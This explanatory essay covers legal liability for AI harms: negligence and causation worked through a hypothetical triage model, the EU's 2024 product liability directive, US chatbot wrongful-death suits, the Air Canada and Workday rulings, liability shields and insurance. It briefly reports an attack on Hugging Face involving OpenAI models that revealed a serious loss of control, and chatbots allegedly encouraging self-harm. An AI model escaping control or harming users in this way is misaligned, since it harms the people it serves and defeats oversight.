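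To show negligence, a person harmed by an AI system needs to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. In a case against a surgeon, other surgeons can testify about normal practice, but AI developers have few settled practices, for example on how finely to divide test results or how long to test a chatbot with teenagers. If she claims instead that the product was defective, the company's care matters less than the product's safety. But every predictive model makes some mistakes, so the mistake that harmed her does not by itself prove a defect. She has to show that the model failed people like her too often, and the company holds most of the data she would need.

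The same data are also evidence on causation. The model missed 60 percent of older patients without fever and about 3 percent of everyone else. If a sound model would have missed only 3 percent of patients like her, it would have caught 57 of every 60 that this model missed, or 95 percent. She could not work this out from the published average.

She must then show that the delay damaged her kidneys. Suppose 50 of every 100 such patients suffer permanent damage after a five-hour wait, and 20 would suffer it even with prompt treatment. The delay accounts for 30 of the 50 injuries, or 60 percent. The chance that a sound model would have spared her is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 percent. American courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so she would win full damages. If 30 patients would have suffered damage anyway, the chance falls to 38 percent and she would normally get nothing,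 although the fault would still have caused more than a third of such injuries. Some US states soften this rule by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery.

A person's own decision usually comes between a chatbot's output and the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response to a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. What it could have known depends partly on its records of his conversations, so a court has reason to examine them before it decides.

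Product liability law does not cover some losses, even when their cause is clear. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes how a federal court dismissed claims about addiction to online platforms because New York product liability law requires a physical injury. Kidney damage would qualify, but months of distress over a chatbot's false accusation might not.

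### Software under the EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes several of these things easier to prove. It replaces a product liability law from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, which the old law did not. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the needs of the intended users and how the product is affected by any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's AI system counts as the manufacturer. The developer of the underlying model can be liable too, as the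 maker of a component, if the model made the product defective.

The injured person can claim the whole sum from any of the liable companies, which then decide among themselves how much each pays. The triage company could not reduce its liability by arguing that the hospital should have checked the model, because a third party's mistake does not reduce the patient's claim. A company also cannot exclude its liability in a contract.

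The manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would fail for the triage model, since doctors have long known that older patients can have serious infections without fever. The manufacturer is also usually not liable for a defect that arose after sale, unless the cause was a software update under its control or its failure to supply a necessary update.

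### A missing test result

Suppose the triage company starts selling the model in Austria in February 2027 and the patient sues there. She shows the court her normal temperature, her low ranking and a doctor's opinion that the model may handle such patients badly. If this makes her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and she asks for the test results by age and symptom. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets without refusing the request.

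| Company's response | Effect on the case |
|---|---|
| It hands over the results, including the 12 out of 30 | She can prove the defect directly |
| It has the results but withholds them | The court presumes that the model was defective |
| It never calculated them | She needs another ground for a presumption |

The last case is the hardest because the company never made the table, so it cannot have withheld it. The court would presume a defect if the patient showed that the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. EU rules on medical devices, for instance, require a manufacturer to show that its device is safe for its intended patients. The company might reply that those rules did not require it to test this group separately.

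Alternatively, she can argue that the case is too technically complex for her to prove, but she must still show that a defect is likely. Her expert might check 25 similar patients in the hospital's records and find that the model ranked 14 of them too low. If the judge considers this enough, the court presumes a defect and the company has to disprove it. A company with good test records might be able to do so, but this one never tested the model on older patients without fever.

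Once she has established the defect, the court also presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Septic shock after a late diagnosis would probably qualify. The company can rebut the presumption, perhaps with medical evidence that her kidneys were already failing when she arrived.

Nobody has tested these presumptions on an AI model yet, and national judges will decide what counts as "plausible" or "excessively" difficult. The patient still needs a lawyer and an expert before the court will order anything. But the directive removes much of the advantage a company could gain from poor records.

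### The directive that the EU withdrew

The product liability rules cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will therefore be liable under these rules if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this gap with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

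A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. It covered claims based on fault, including claims for discrimination or financial loss where national law allows them. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

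The attack on Hugging Face has revived the argument. Hugging Face could not claim under the new product rules because it is a business, and OpenAI had not put the models on the market. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, says lawmakers are concerned that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

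Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, and that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants it to cover testing and development. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act provides for fines and orders, but a fine would not repay Hugging Face for repairing its systems.

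### Chatbot cases in American courts

In the United States, the first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its messages, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

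Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the case, also stresses that the judge kept Google and the app's two founders as defendants. Garcia had alleged that Google gave the company significant help and knew of the danger, and the founders remained because of their personal involvement in the product. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle the case and related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Nation (2026) reports that they kept the terms secret and did not admit liability. The families may have received a good sum, but no court decided whether the app was defective.

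*Raine v. OpenAI* may get further. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (liability without proof of fault). They allege that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents also contend OpenAI could have blocked such conversations with technology it already used on requests for copyrighted material. That claim matters because a design is easier to call defective if the company had a safer alternative.

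OpenAI has replied that Raine broke its terms of use, had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and received more than 100 suggestions to seek help. This is mainly an argument about causation, and a newer case seems designed to withstand it. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who also died by suicide, had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. These claims come from his family's lawyers, and OpenAI can still contest them.

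Raine's case is now grouped with others before one judge in San Francisco (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The group began with twelve cases in February (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Grouping saves each family from paying for the same experts and requesting the same files. None of these cases appears to have reached a jury.

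Other judges have made more limited decisions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and himself. That month a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). She got the temporary order within about a week of suing, which suggests that a private suit can sometimes prevent harm as well as compensate for it.

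The most relevant verdict of 2026 came in March, when a California jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a woman who had used their social media apps compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The trial judge had rejected Meta's defence under Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. AI developers may find that defence even harder to use, because their own models write the messages.

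Six million dollars is trivial to either company, but thousands of similar suits were pending, and a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion. Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents the woman and has also sued OpenAI, said in OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (2026) that companies will change only if they have to bear the cost of safety themselves.

### What companies had to hand over

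The social media cases also show how much a court order can uncover. Plaintiffs' filings that became public in November 2025 described a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the research, and one employee worried that the company would look like a tobacco firm that had withheld its findings about cigarettes. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed. Outsiders had not known about the findings, but a jury can weigh them against Meta's explanation.

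In January 2026, documents from New Mexico's suit against Meta showed that safety staff had objected to AI companions that could engage in romantic role-play involving minors. The state alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected stricter limits. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. This is possible, since each side in a lawsuit chooses documents that support its case.

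Companies can withhold some files as confidential legal advice. In September a federal judge made Meta reconsider its confidentiality claims for 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a culture of abuse, and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. An AI developer could try to withhold discussions of a dangerous test result by copying a lawyer into all of them, so judges need to check such claims.

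Disclosure can also be painful for the people who sue. OpenAI asked the Raine family for a list of those who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs and eulogies. A settlement usually ends the search for evidence. Other developers might have learned from Character.AI's internal files what went wrong with its app, but the settlement made the public much less likely to see them.

### Who pays, the developer or the deployer?

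In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares for a trip after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the website correctly said the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

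A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. He did not have to find out who had built the chatbot. If a supplier was at fault, Air Canada could pursue it much more easily than he could, because the airline had chosen the supplier and presumably had a contract with it.

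In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a developer of hiring software, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

Workday argued that employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly given it the task of rejecting applicants. The judge contrasted Workday's role with that of a spreadsheet maker, who takes no part in the choice. In May 2025 the judge also let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. The court has not ruled that the software discriminates, and the case does not appear to have reached trial.

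Under both rulings, responsibility depends on who controlled the task. A deployer answers for what it tells its customers, and a developer may also have to answer if its product makes the decision. If nurses only glance at the triage model's ranking, the hospital bears more of the responsibility. If the hospital's rules require nurses to follow the ranking, the developer's position is closer to Workday's. The patient would usually be safest suing both the hospital and the developer, since each is likely to blame the other.

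### Should a certificate protect the developer?

Developers complain that they cannot know in advance what a jury will consider careful. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed to address this by having the attorney general license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. The original version gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. An amended version gave them only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

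The bill did not pass that year, but the idea has spread. The FRONTIER Act in Congress, for example, uses similar licensed verifiers. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would instead reward disclosure. If a developer published documentation, the bill would protect it from liability when doctors or other professionals use its product. The triage patient might then have been able to sue only the hospital.

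The best argument for a liability shield is that it gives developers a reason to accept outside checks that the law doesn't require. Expert bodies can also update a standard faster than a legislature, and probably judge a safeguard better than a jury. JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who goes further and opposes liability without fault for AI. He argues that courts see the people AI injures but not the people it helps, so they may discourage systems that do more good than harm.

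McGinnis has identified a real bias, but a liability shield is a poor remedy for it. If the triage model saves many more people than it injures, the company can earn enough from it to compensate the people it injures. A shield would make the injured patient bear the loss for everyone else's benefit.

Certifiers also compete for developers' business, so they have the same conflict of interest as the auditors under Gujarat's old rules. A liability shield makes this conflict worse because it makes the certificate more valuable to the developer. It also means that a lenient certifier takes away the victim's claim as well as giving bad advice. If a judge dismisses a case because of a certificate, the patient may never see the test results that would show whether the company deserved the certificate.

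American law already has a comparable shield for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that have passed the full federal approval process. Regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. Devices that pass a quicker review, which then took about 20 hours, do not get the same protection. The distinction is sensible, but even 1,200 hours of review cannot reveal every fault, and patients injured by an approved device can be left without compensation.

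A more defensible version of SB 813 would protect a certified developer only from punitive damages, or let the certificate count as evidence of care without settling the case. The developer should lose either benefit if it withheld relevant results from the certifier or released a substantially different version of its system after certification. For vaccines, Congress instead restricted suits against manufacturers in 1986 but created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured people without proof of fault. An EU country could not adopt a shield like SB 813's original one for claims under the new product liability directive, which forbids national laws that limit how far a manufacturer is liable to the injured person.

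### Insurance and the limits of a developer's assets

A successful claim is worth only what the developer can pay. When the implant maker PIP went bankrupt, its patients had to pursue the certifier instead. A small company that sells a triage model could collapse after a few dozen serious injuries. Insurance helps with harms of this size. It also gives the insurer a reason to inspect the model beforehand and to charge more if the company has not tested it on older patients. The EU's directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance, but it lets countries set up compensation schemes for people who cannot collect from an insolvent company.

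Insurers need past claims to set a price, and AI has produced few. They also fear that one fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. In 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from business policies. In October of that year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Anthropic had just agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, five times that maximum, to settle a copyright case.

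A catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, and this weakens liability as a deterrent. Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion, and each year its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage:

*expected harm to the public = 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year*

*expected cost to the developer = 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million a year*

A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth the money to the public, but not to a developer that considered only its own losses. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, because the premium would reflect more of the harm. But no insurer would cover $200 billion for one company, given that all the world's natural disasters have recently cost insurers somewhat more than $100 billion a year.

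American nuclear operators share the risk of a large accident. Each buys $500 million of insurance, and if damages exceed that, all the operators must contribute to a pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. However, the law caps their liability at that total, so the public could bear any further losses. A pool of frontier AI developers would also have far fewer members than the nuclear pool, which covers more than 90 reactors.

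The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another solution in 2024. When a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, so that the developer pays for that risk while it still has the money. In the example, the developer could not pay $180 billion of the possible damage, which amounts to $180 million a year in expected harm. If ten smaller incidents a year reached court, the court would add $18 million in punitive damages to each.

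This would suit an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage but revealed a serious loss of control. The weakness is that a judge would have to choose the 1 in 1,000 figure, which even the developer's own validators cannot check against experience. A legislature would probably also have to authorise such awards, since American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.
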